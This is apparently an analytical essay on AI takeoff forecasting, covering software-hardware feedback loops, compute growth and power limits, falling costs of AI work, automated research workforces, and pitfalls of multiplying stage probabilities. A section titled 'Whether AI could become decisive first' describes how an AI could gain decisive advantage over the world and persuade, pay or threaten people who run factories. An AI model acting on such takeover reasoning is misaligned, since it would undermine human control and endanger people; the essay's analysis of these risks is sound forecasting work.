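The software and hardware loops may be able to sustain themselves together even if neither can do so alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive and higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

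Their condition uses a matrix, a grid of numbers giving the strength of the feedback from each sector to every other sector after diminishing returns. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is the factor by which each round of feedback eventually multiplies a gain, and growth accelerates if it is above 1.

Take a made-up case with two sectors, software and chips. A 1 per cent improvement in software leads to a further 0.7 per cent in software and 0.4 per cent in chips. A 1 per cent improvement in chips leads to 0.5 per cent in each. The matrix has the rows (0.7, 0.5) for software and (0.4, 0.5) for chips. Its eigenvalues *x* satisfy

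(0.7 − *x*)(0.5 − *x*) = 0.5 × 0.4

and the larger one is about 1.06. The table follows an initial 1 per cent gain in software. It shows the further gain in each round, in per cent.

| Round | Software, if chips never improve | Software, with both sectors | Chips, with both sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
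| 5 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.07 | 0.77 |

The gain in software almost disappears without a contribution from chips. When the sectors feed back into each other, the gain shrinks at first and then grows by about 6 per cent a round.

Takeoff can still be slow if the eigenvalue is just above 1. At 1.06, the gains double about every 12 rounds, which takes about three years if a round lasts three months, but about 37 years if a round lasts three years. The time needed to design and build chips therefore matters as much as whether the eigenvalue exceeds 1.

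Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use a simpler rule, which is to add the *r* values of the loops and check whether the total exceeds 1. This is a special case of the eigenvalue condition, in which better software and better chips enlarge the AI workforce equally and that workforce improves both. With *r* values of 0.7 and 0.5, the rows of the matrix are (0.7, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5), and the largest eigenvalue is their sum, 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. The rule is too optimistic if progress in one sector does less for the other, as in the first example.

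Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also simulate an economy based on recent trends in AI. If AI fully automates software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. The result is best read as showing how little automation outside software is enough for runaway growth in the model. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough. But they assume full automation of software research, which is one of the main things that sceptics of a near takeoff doubt.

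A single slow step can greatly weaken a loop. Cunningham and colleagues calculate a loop's strength by multiplying the strengths of its steps. If a 1 per cent gain in AI capability improves chip designs by 2 per cent, but a 1 per cent improvement in designs adds only 0.2 per cent to the computing power that factories deliver, the two steps together have a strength of 0.4.

### How fast computing capacity is growing

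AI hardware was already expanding very quickly before AI could automate much of its production. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that global AI computing capacity had doubled every seven months since 2022, growing about 3.3-fold a year. More recent figures are lower. In October, Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. There were signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

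Growth in computing power understates growth in AI labour. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. If that continued, the number of agents the world could run would grow considerably faster than its computing power, even if the models did not improve further.

*AI 2027* forecasts that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. At a faster rate of 2.6-fold a year, a stock of 15 million in late 2025 would reach about 101 million by then. So the forecast looks about right, and the scenario may not need AI to speed up chip production.

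The computing power of leading AI supercomputers has grown through both more chips and better ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading systems contained 1.6 times as many chips each year, and that each chip was about 1.6 times as powerful. The systems' cost and power use doubled every year. If AI improved only chip design, chips would get better faster, but increasing their number would still depend on people.

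Individual sites are growing even faster. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents. By May 2026, the largest was Meta's Prometheus site, at 760,000. Epoch AI expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. These projections imply a doubling time of about ten months, so growth may slow, although companies could still announce larger sites or finish existing ones sooner.

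Factories can sometimes increase output quickly. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped 65 per cent more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were also more powerful. But these figures cover only one type of chip from one supplier, and if making more of them uses factory capacity that would otherwise have gone to competing chips, world supply grows less than the figures suggest.

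Memory could also limit supply. AI chips need fast memory that only three companies make in large quantities, so doubling a factory's processor output would not help much if memory output stayed the same. Nearby residents may also oppose data centres because of noise, water use and higher electricity bills. If a council refuses a permit, AI engineers can't solve the problem with a better design, though companies can build elsewhere.

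The power constraint is harder to avoid. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, more slowly than the record for computing capacity, which implies that computing per watt has risen about 1.4-fold a year. If the hardware loop compressed three years of 2.5-fold annual growth into one, computing capacity would rise about 16-fold. Even with three years of efficiency improvements, the chips would need more than five times as much power.

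Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over 10 gigawatts, before counting servers and cooling. Expanding that stock fivefold in a year would require at least another 40 gigawatts, enough for about 40 million American homes. Building that much capacity in a year would be extraordinary even if AI did all the planning. A hardware takeoff measured in months would therefore need enormous gains in efficiency or a much faster way to build power plants.

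### What happens if compute growth slows

Compute could also grow more slowly than it has so far, for lack of money, power or chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much this would delay AI capabilities. In their model, time horizons rise as a power of effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency depends on compute for experiments. If *g* is the growth rate of both training and experimental compute, then over the long run

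growth of time horizon = γ(1 + λ/β)*g*

where γ is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1 per cent more effective compute, and λ/β is the return to experimental compute. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of time horizons. The model assumes that research labour is not the constraint, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start.

The researchers tested part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family used almost the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope fitted the data well over about four orders of magnitude, though the gains seemed to level off a little at the top. Most time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive.

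OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its compute spending implied a slowdown from about 2028. Under that projection, the 50% time horizon would reach one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon would reach it seven years later than on the old trend. Higher thresholds have longer delays because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after the slowdown.

Horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month doubling time behind these dates. At the pace press reports give for METR's latest tests, models would reach a horizon of one working month in 2027, before the slowdown begins. They would reach ten working years around May 2029 if compute kept growing at the same rate, or around September 2030 if its growth halved at the start of 2028. A slowdown would do little to stop AI from completing small research projects, but it could delay the largest ones by more than a year.

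Recent history also casts some doubt on the proportional relationship. In the original data, OpenAI's research compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, or doubled every six months, while many forecasters estimate that horizons double about every four months. This comparison is rough because total compute is not the same as research compute, but it suggests that something else, such as better training data or reasoning models, also contributed to longer horizons. If so, slower compute growth would delay progress by less than Whitfill and colleagues predict.

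### Whether AI could become decisive first

Forecasters disagree about whether AI could become powerful enough to overrule or overpower the rest of the world before it automates chip production. Those who think this is possible point out that software can improve within weeks, while factories take years to build. If existing chips can run millions of AI systems doing research, those systems may get far ahead of human experts before anyone finishes a robot-built factory.

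Others expect hardware to keep pace with software. AI progress has come from more chips, better algorithms and more money together. Algorithms have always been able to change faster than factories, so the historical trend already reflects this difference. On this view, the difference gives no special reason to expect software to get far ahead of hardware just as AI becomes dangerous.

The growth rates leave room for either view. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises 3.5-fold a year while laboratories use four times as much compute and 1.6 times as much research labour, and compute has a weight of 40 per cent in research. The return to labour alone is then

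0.6 × ln 3.5 / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) ≈ 0.9

which is slightly too low for software to accelerate on fixed chips. If efficiency rises fourfold instead, the answer is 0.99. If each doubling of efficiency is worth two doublings of the AI workforce, as Forethought assumes, even the lower estimate rises to 1.8. Small differences in the assumptions decide whether AI needs more hardware at all.

If the software loop is just below the threshold, a small contribution from hardware is enough to cross it. In the two-sector example, suppose software's effect on itself is 0.9 and chips' effect on themselves is 0.5. An effect of 0.23 by each sector on the other would raise the eigenvalue above 1. But hardware's contribution would arrive only as fast as companies could make and install the chips, which supports the case for a slower takeoff.

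AI also doesn't have to automate chip production to get more chips, because people are already building them. If automated factories took three years to arrive and AI computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world would have about 16 times as much capacity by then. An AI could gain a decisive advantage during those years without automated factories or a software explosion on fixed hardware.

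An AI system would still depend on people to replace broken chips, run power plants and deliver materials. It would therefore have a strong reason not to destroy human society, at least until robots could take over the work. This dependence gives much less reason to expect that people would remain in control, because the system would not need to replace the people who run the factories if it could persuade, pay or threaten them.

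## What the compute costs

The laboratory scenarios fail if AI labour is still too expensive when it becomes good enough. The hardware loop also depends on investors continuing to pay for factories and power plants. The low-compute scenarios assume little spending on compute, but someone still has to pay for the search that finds the algorithm.

The cost of AI can refer to at least four things: the price of a unit of compute, a token of model output, a completed task, or a training run at the frontier. Forecasts often treat these as one number, although in recent years compute has become cheaper slowly, completed tasks have become cheaper very quickly, and the largest training runs have become more expensive.

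### Compute and training runs

The computing power per dollar of graphics chips used for machine learning has doubled about every two years, according to research cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same rate, with the cost of a given amount of computing falling 30 per cent a year. Shortages could interrupt this trend. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *Our latest work* page that memory had grown to nearly two thirds of the component cost of AI chips, and that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

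Cheaper compute has not made frontier training cheaper, because developers buy so much more of it. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year and the price per unit falls 30 per cent a year, the cost of those runs grows 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest at the time of writing, and will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

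### Tokens

Token prices are harder to track because the models keep changing. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 posted prices for text and code models with capability scores estimated from public benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of any given model fell about 7 per cent a year. But companies kept releasing more capable models at similar prices, so the price per token at constant capability fell about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent.

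The result depends on how one measures capability. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that their questions were in some models' training data. When Zhu removed those six, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated fall in price slowed to about 30 per cent a year. In two of the three versions of that calculation, the data no longer ruled out a constant price.

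The size of the fall also depends on the months chosen. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Starting one month later lowers the yearly fall to 35 per cent. Adding August 2026 raises it to 52 per cent, but the August prices came from a different source, and most models available in both July and August had not changed in price.

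Epoch AI's earlier estimates show much faster price declines. Chan and colleagues cite its finding that the price of reaching a given level of capability fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that reached each level, while Zhu's main index covers the whole market. This difference in method cannot be the only reason for the gap, because even the prices of the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell by only 37 to 57 per cent a year.

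The rate at which prices fall probably also depends on the period measured. The price falls in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* occurred between April 2023 and March 2025, when the market was young. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives an even earlier example: generating a million words cost about $25 with GPT-3 in 2022 and almost $1 with an equally good model in 2023. It adds that some price falls may reflect smaller markups rather than better technology. A forecaster who extends these early rates to the end of the decade is assuming that competition will keep cutting prices as it did when the market was young.

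### Completed tasks

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, and one can rise while the other falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. The total cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled.

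Gundlach and co-authors measured the cost of running whole benchmarks in this way, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The table shows how many times cheaper a fixed score became each year.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
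| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A value below 1 would mean that costs rose, so the software result is consistent with no progress. The rate also varied with the difficulty of the target. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest.

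Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of this came from better algorithms by looking at open-weight models. Anyone can run these models, so sellers have little room for markups. Their costs fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and mathematics tests. Dividing by the improvement in hardware leaves an algorithmic gain of about threefold a year. But this estimate covers only the most cost-effective models. When the researchers included every open-weight model, the algorithmic gain on the science test disappeared.

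In September 2026 Epoch AI published a higher estimate, that AI was becoming 13 times cheaper each year. The estimate uses the cheapest combination of model and reasoning setting that reaches each level of performance. Zhu also tried to build a price index for completed tasks, but withdrew the result reported in the paper's first version. Depending on the method and the months covered, the index more than doubles each year, rises 36 per cent or falls 38 per cent, and none of these results is distinguishable from no change. Zhu had only a single measurement of the number of tokens each model needs, taken in mid-2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The index also covers only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so it does not test the 13-fold figure.

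All these estimates measure how quickly the cost of a fixed level of performance falls. But the cost of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year in the *Price of Progress* data. Although that range is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, an increase is plausible because the best models are often larger and reason for longer.

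### Whether longer reasoning keeps AI expensive

Ord argues that recent gains in capability at the frontier have made models much more expensive to run. Reinforcement learning improves reasoning models partly by teaching them to make good use of longer chains of thought. In one of his examples, it added about 1 per cent to the cost of training, but the model then wrote about 30 times as much for each answer. A company can spread the training cost over all its users, but it pays for the extra text with every answer.

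He also argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns unless models are allowed to think for longer. His evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much compute for inference raised the model's score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 per cent, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, a gain of 60 points would take 10,000 times as much training compute.

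If capability depends on long reasoning, a laboratory can run fewer automated researchers on the same chips. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the policy research centre GovAI, adds that the first human-level AI system would then cost more to run.

In its reply, Epoch AI accepts that gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer reasoning, but doubts that the cost will stay high. Developers can train small models to imitate large ones, teach models to reason more concisely and run them on better chips. Epoch AI estimates that together these reduce costs very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

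In its reply, Epoch AI also questions the charts. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes, and there were few data points. In another study, a different training method has since more than doubled the slope, though with much less compute. But Epoch AI concedes that costs may stop falling so fast. Very small models may be unable to act as good general agents no matter how developers train them, and models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but are more brittle elsewhere.

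Progress has depended on extra spending more in some subjects than in others. On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a correct answer among the most cost-effective models rose about 3.7-fold a year, but only about twofold after Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for the cost of running the test. The adjustment made much less difference for mathematics and software. They suggest reinforcement learning may have helped more in those subjects without directly raising inference costs. If so, Ord's concern is weakest in the subjects most useful for automated AI research.

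Bills can also rise for a harmless reason. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models use more compute partly because they now complete larger tasks. If an AI system does ten hours of human work for ten times the cost of one hour, its labour is no more expensive per hour than before. This doesn't explain why record scores on a fixed benchmark cost more, although a model can only set a record by solving questions that earlier models couldn't solve.

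Epoch AI's reply is good enough for most customers, who can wait a year for the price to fall. A laboratory attempting a takeoff can't wait, because it needs its newest model to help build the next one. If its compute budget grows 2.8-fold a year and the cost of frontier-level work grows threefold, it can afford slightly less of that work each year. If the cost grows 18-fold, that amount falls by more than five-sixths each year. A sensible laboratory would give routine coding to last year's models and save the newest for difficult decisions, but it would still have far fewer of its best AI researchers than a simple token count suggests.

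### The cost of an hour's work

An AI system's cost per hour of human work is the cost of a completed task divided by the time a skilled person would need for it. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, current frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3 per cent of what a person would cost, or about $3 per hour of human work if the person costs $100 an hour. That share has not risen as the tasks have become longer.

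A calculation from token counts gives a similar answer. Chan and colleagues assume that a researcher's eight-hour day takes 500,000 tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that day would cost $5, or about 63 cents an hour. Ten times as many tokens would cost about $6 an hour. An agent also has to read files and its own earlier work, which adds to the cost.

Ord's figures for older models are much higher. He puts GPT-5 at about $13 an hour for tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour for tasks that take two hours. A 45-minute task then costs about $10 and a two-hour task $240, so a task less than three times as long costs 24 times as much. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability, more than a person would. Costs rise so steeply near a model's limit that the estimate depends heavily on the task length chosen, which may explain part of the gap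 between these figures and Redwood's.

Even $120 an hour could be a bargain for an AI company, since a researcher who costs $1 million a year and works 2,000 hours costs $500 an hour. Most of the other figures are below $25 an hour, the maximum cost that some forecasters set for AI able to do nearly all human work. But these figures apply only to work that AI can already do.

Failure and checking can cost more than the AI work itself. For example, a task that takes a person eight hours costs $800 at $100 an hour. Suppose an AI system attempts it for $24 and succeeds half the time. If a person needs an hour to check each attempt, a success takes on average two attempts and two checks, which cost $248 in total. Only $48 of that is for the AI work. The true cost may be higher, because more attempts do not help with tasks that a model always fails.

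The first system that can do a whole research project may be far more expensive than today's coding agents. If it initially costs ten times as much as a human researcher and its price falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, it would match the human wage after 12 to 17 months. High running costs would then delay a takeoff by a year or so rather than prevent it. If costs instead fall at Zhu's 40 per cent a year, matching the wage would take four and a half years, though Zhu's rate is for tokens and doesn't account for any reduction in the number of tokens needed.

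### How many researchers a laboratory could run

The estimate of 20 million AI researchers by Chan and colleagues leaves no chips for customers. If a laboratory gives only part of its capacity to research, then

number of researchers = *s* × *T* / *w*

*T* is the number of tokens the laboratory's chips can produce in a day, *s* is the share it gives to research, and *w* is the number of tokens needed to do one day of a researcher's work. Chan and colleagues set *s* at 1, *T* at 10¹³ and *w* at 500,000. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, whose method they follow, estimates 7 million digital workers.

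Varying both *s* and *w* gives a very wide range:

| Share for research | *w* = 50,000 | *w* = 500,000 | *w* = 5 million | *w* = 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 million | 20 million | 2 million | 200,000 |
| 10% | 20 million | 2 million | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% | 2 million | 200,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |

Using ten times as much compute per token has the same effect as needing ten times as many tokens, so the right-hand columns also cover larger models. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The table gives an AI workforce that small only in its most pessimistic corner, where both inputs are a hundred times worse than in the central estimate. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that a laboratory could run far more AI researchers than it has human ones, provided that the system exists and costs about as much to run as today's.

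OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem offers a rough check on *w*. If about 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, each wrote about 1.2 million every eight hours, which is somewhat above the central estimate but well inside the range. The comparison could mislead in either direction, because nobody knows how many days of human work an agent's eight hours replaced. At $10 per million tokens, the effort would have cost $1.3 million, slightly more than the prize, and used 1.3 per cent of the tokens that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day.

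Giving up customers would be expensive, since 10¹³ tokens are worth $100 million a day at the same illustrative price. A tenth of those tokens would support 2 million automated researchers for about $3.7 billion a year, less than the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024. The money for a very large automated workforce is therefore available, but finding compute for its experiments is harder.

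A few million digital workers would transform a laboratory much more easily than an economy. Epoch AI notes that its 7 million digital workers are too few to drive explosive growth, even if they could fully substitute for people, because the world's working population is hundreds of times larger. *Counting AGIs*, which estimates the number of systems by dividing total computing power by the amount each one needs, compares 100 million systems as productive as typical American workers to nearly doubling the US workforce. The hardware loop needs workers on that scale. By October 2026, Epoch AI was projecting that planned chips could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, though today's agents cannot do most of those workers' jobs.

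### Whether a small group could afford it

In the low-compute scenarios, a small group with the right algorithm could overtake companies with far more hardware. One estimate from the debate over Byrnes's proposal puts the price of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps the computation in a human lifetime of thinking, at about $200,000 in 2025 and about $30,000 five years later. That drop is consistent with compute prices falling 30 per cent a year.

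However, $200,000 pays for one training run by someone who already knows what to do. A child also starts with a brain design that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find, and the cost of that search is not part of the cost of a lifetime's thinking. A more realistic budget might look like this:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One successful run | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | $0.2 million |
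| Failed experiments | As much compute as 100 full runs | $20 million |
| Researchers | Ten people for five years at $300,000 a year | $15 million |
| Running 1,000 copies for a year | $200,000 buys 30 years of thinking | $6.7 million |

Under these assumptions, the total is about $42 million, or 200 times the headline figure. The assumptions are only illustrative, and the number of failures could be far larger. The total also excludes the cost of data. A brain-like system might not need the text and worked examples on which language-model companies spend billions, but it would need something to learn from. If it learned from a detailed simulated world, running that simulation could cost more than running the system itself.

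Even so, a well-funded start-up could raise $42 million. If Byrnes is right about the algorithm, money would not stop a small group from finding it. A large workforce would be much harder to fund, since a million copies would cost about $6.7 billion a year on the same assumptions. His scenario doesn't depend on a large workforce, because the system's superiority comes from its learning algorithm. A group that did need more copies could pay for them with what the first ones earned. Each copy would cost about 76 cents an hour to run, so one whose work sold for $25 an hour could pay for more than 30 others. This would take time and attract attention, which would make a secret takeoff harder.

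Small groups have much less chance of starting a takeoff with language models. At the same price per FLOP, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $67 million. If final runs use a tenth of all research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the total cost is about $670 million. A small group can avoid much of this cost by starting from an open model. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. But the group would still lack the chips to run experiments and large numbers of AI researchers, and the leading laboratories could use the same open models with far more compute.

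### How the largest projects raise their money

Investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4 per cent of US GDP in early 2026, or more than $400 billion a year. That is about 10,000 times the cost of the $42 million project. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are investing more, as a share of GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. Governments funded those programmes with taxes, but AI companies have to persuade investors that customers will eventually cover the cost.

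The biggest technology firms have so far paid for much of their building with profits from older businesses, but Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending at five of them would soon exceed the cash from their operations. Specialised AI developers depend more on outside investors and on selling access to their models, which gives them a reason to keep serving customers even when their own automated researchers could use the chips.

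Falling prices make revenue harder to sustain. If the price of a task falls tenfold each year, customers have to buy ten times as many tasks to keep revenue level, unless they move to newer, more expensive models. Demand has kept up so far, and Epoch AI estimates that it was growing faster than the supply of tokens in May 2026. A shortage helps AI companies raise money, but it also makes every hour of automated research more expensive.

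Epoch AI lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why AI investment might depart from its trend before 2030. Such a change would hurt the hardware loop most, because every round of building needs new money. A software takeoff is less exposed, since it could run on chips that companies have already bought. If investors lost confidence and customers stopped paying for tokens, renting those chips would probably become cheaper. A laboratory with enough cash to pay its staff and electricity bills could then devote a larger share of its chips to research.

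## How the assumptions combine into one probability

A forecaster who has a probability for each assumption still has to combine them into one. The basic rule is multiplication. For three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B in a world where A has happened. The rule is exact for any number of events, including events that affect one another. A forecaster can still get a bad answer from it by putting in the wrong probabilities, or by listing events that the outcome doesn't need.

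### Ten steps and 0.4 per cent

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied this rule to AI. They wrote the paper for an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which had set the target as machines that could do nearly all valuable work for about what people cost, or less. They took this to mean that the machines would be widely used before 2043, including for physical jobs, at no more than $25 an hour.

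Each probability in the table is conditional on the steps above it succeeding. The last column gives a rough judgment of how the outlook had changed by November 2026.

| Step | Probability | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find algorithms that can learn almost any human job | 60% | Easier |
| Training takes less time than a person needs to learn the job | 40% | Easier where a computer can score the work |
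| An hour's worth of human work costs under $25 to run | 16% | Easier, at least for work AI can already do |
| Factories make good robots cheaply and in large numbers | 60% | Unclear |
| Chip and electricity output grows enough | 46% | Easier for chips, less so for power |
| Governments do not delay it past the deadline | 70% | Possibly harder |
| Advanced AI does not itself cause such a delay | 90% | Possibly harder |
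| No war does | 70% | Slightly easier |
| No pandemic does | 90% | Slightly easier |
| No economic depression does | 95% | Slightly easier |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4 per cent, although none of them looks extreme. Their geometric mean, the value that would give the same product if it were assigned to every step, is 58 per cent. That mean would have to be 79 per cent for the overall probability to reach 10 per cent, and 93 per cent for it to reach 50 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying so many steps will nearly always give a low probability, and they invite readers to try their own estimates.

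"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gives the cost step its lowest probability because it bases its estimate of the computation AI needs on the human brain. It estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ floating-point operations a second, which would take at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It also estimates that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and projects an improvement of at most a factor of 100. AI would then have to do a person's work with about a thousandth of the brain's computation. The paper treats this as unlikely but possible, since AI might need anywhere from 10,000 times less computation than a brain to 10,000 times more.

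The cost step now looks much easier, because models already do some work for a few dollars per hour of human labour replaced. The algorithm step also looks much easier, because models can finish much longer software tasks than they could in 2023. Training on many automatically scored tasks at once is the kind of fast learning the second step requires, though it works best for code and mathematics. Chip supply is also growing quickly.

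Success on these steps may make deliberate delay more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected governments to intervene more as machines became more capable, and thought an advanced but expensive AI might advise people to slow down. The risks of war, pandemic and depression before the deadline have fallen slightly because less time remains. If the yearly risk of a derailing war is constant, the chance of avoiding one has risen from 70 per cent to about 74 after more than three years without such a war.

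If a reader now assigns probabilities of 90 per cent to the algorithms, 70 per cent to fast learning, 90 per cent to the cost and 80 per cent to chips and power, and leaves the other numbers unchanged, the product rises from 0.4 per cent to about 10 per cent. These values are illustrative, but they show how much a few revisions can change the result. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the robots and the five possible delays.

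The original figure is also a poor guide to a takeoff inside a laboratory, which needs no robots and perhaps not much more chip production. Without those two steps, the product rises to 1.4 per cent. Much of the doubt is about the date. Sanders guessed, without much thought, that the chance was about 3 per cent by 2053, and the paper's estimate is 41 per cent by 2100.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

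Yudkowsky thinks nobody should forecast this way, because a forecaster can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. He calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. The entry *Multiple stage fallacy* on the reference website Arbital illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50 per cent chance at each stage, or about 2 per cent overall.

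By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75 per cent. The low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable, since the result surprised many people. The clearer mistake was giving him only a 50 per cent chance at each of the last two stages. It should have been well above that, because a candidate who has already won four difficult contests is probably much stronger than he first looked.

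This is a failure to condition on the earlier steps, and people can make it even when they know the rule, as Silver certainly did. Arbital suggests that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. Someone who doubts that AI will ever do good research may therefore find it hard to say what else would be true if it did.

Another error is to overlook alternative routes by including a step in the product that the outcome doesn't require. Silver's sixth stage was a possible fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand, so there was no fight.

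The remaining error is avoiding high probabilities. A 75 per cent chance of passing two stages means giving them something like 80 and 90 per cent, which forecasters who have read about overconfidence may hesitate to do. They can check for this error by splitting a step into parts. If an event has an even chance of happening, two equally difficult parts should get about 71 per cent each, and four should get about 84 per cent each. A forecaster who gives each of the four parts 70 per cent has cut the total from 50 to 24 per cent without learning anything new about the event.

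Yudkowsky's advice to abandon the method goes too far. Companies use it, apparently with decent results, to estimate how many website visitors will buy something. They can calculate the conditional probabilities directly by counting how many people go on from each stage to the next. Nobody has records like that for AI takeoffs, so for each assumption a forecaster has to imagine a world where the earlier ones hold and estimate the probability from there.

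Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the fallacy and tried to avoid it. Their 46 per cent for chips and power, for example, is much higher than they would have given without assuming the earlier steps. They were less thorough elsewhere. For depressions, they started from a historical rate of one every 200 years, and a reader objected that the rate might be very different in an economy about to automate nearly all work. That step hardly affects the product, but the same problem arises with steps that affect it more.

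### Shared causes and second routes

The combined probability can depend heavily on whether the steps are independent. If four steps are independent and each has a 70 per cent chance of success, the probability that all four succeed is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24.

Now suppose the steps share a cause. In half of all possible worlds AI research turns out to be easy, and each step has a 95 per cent chance. In the other half it is hard, and each has a 45 per cent chance. Every step still averages 70 per cent, but the chance that all four succeed is

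(0.95⁴ + 0.45⁴) / 2 = (0.815 + 0.041) / 2 ≈ 0.43

The multiplication rule gives the same answer if the forecaster updates after every success:

| Step | Probability if the earlier steps succeed | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

Each success is evidence that research is easy, so it raises the probability that the next step will succeed too. If a forecaster correctly estimates that each of four steps has a 0.70 probability on its own, multiplying those estimates gives 0.24, which is little more than half the correct combined probability.

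Several assumptions behind a takeoff probably share causes. If small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models, algorithms can improve without bigger training runs, automated researchers are more likely to keep accelerating, and a laboratory can make more progress with its existing chips. If they don't, all three become less likely.

Dependence can also lower the combined probability. Suppose that in half of possible worlds one step has a 95 per cent chance and another has 45 per cent, and in the other half these chances are reversed. Both steps then succeed with a probability of about 43 per cent, compared with 49 per cent if they were independent. This kind of dependence would arise if more capable AI provoked stricter regulation.

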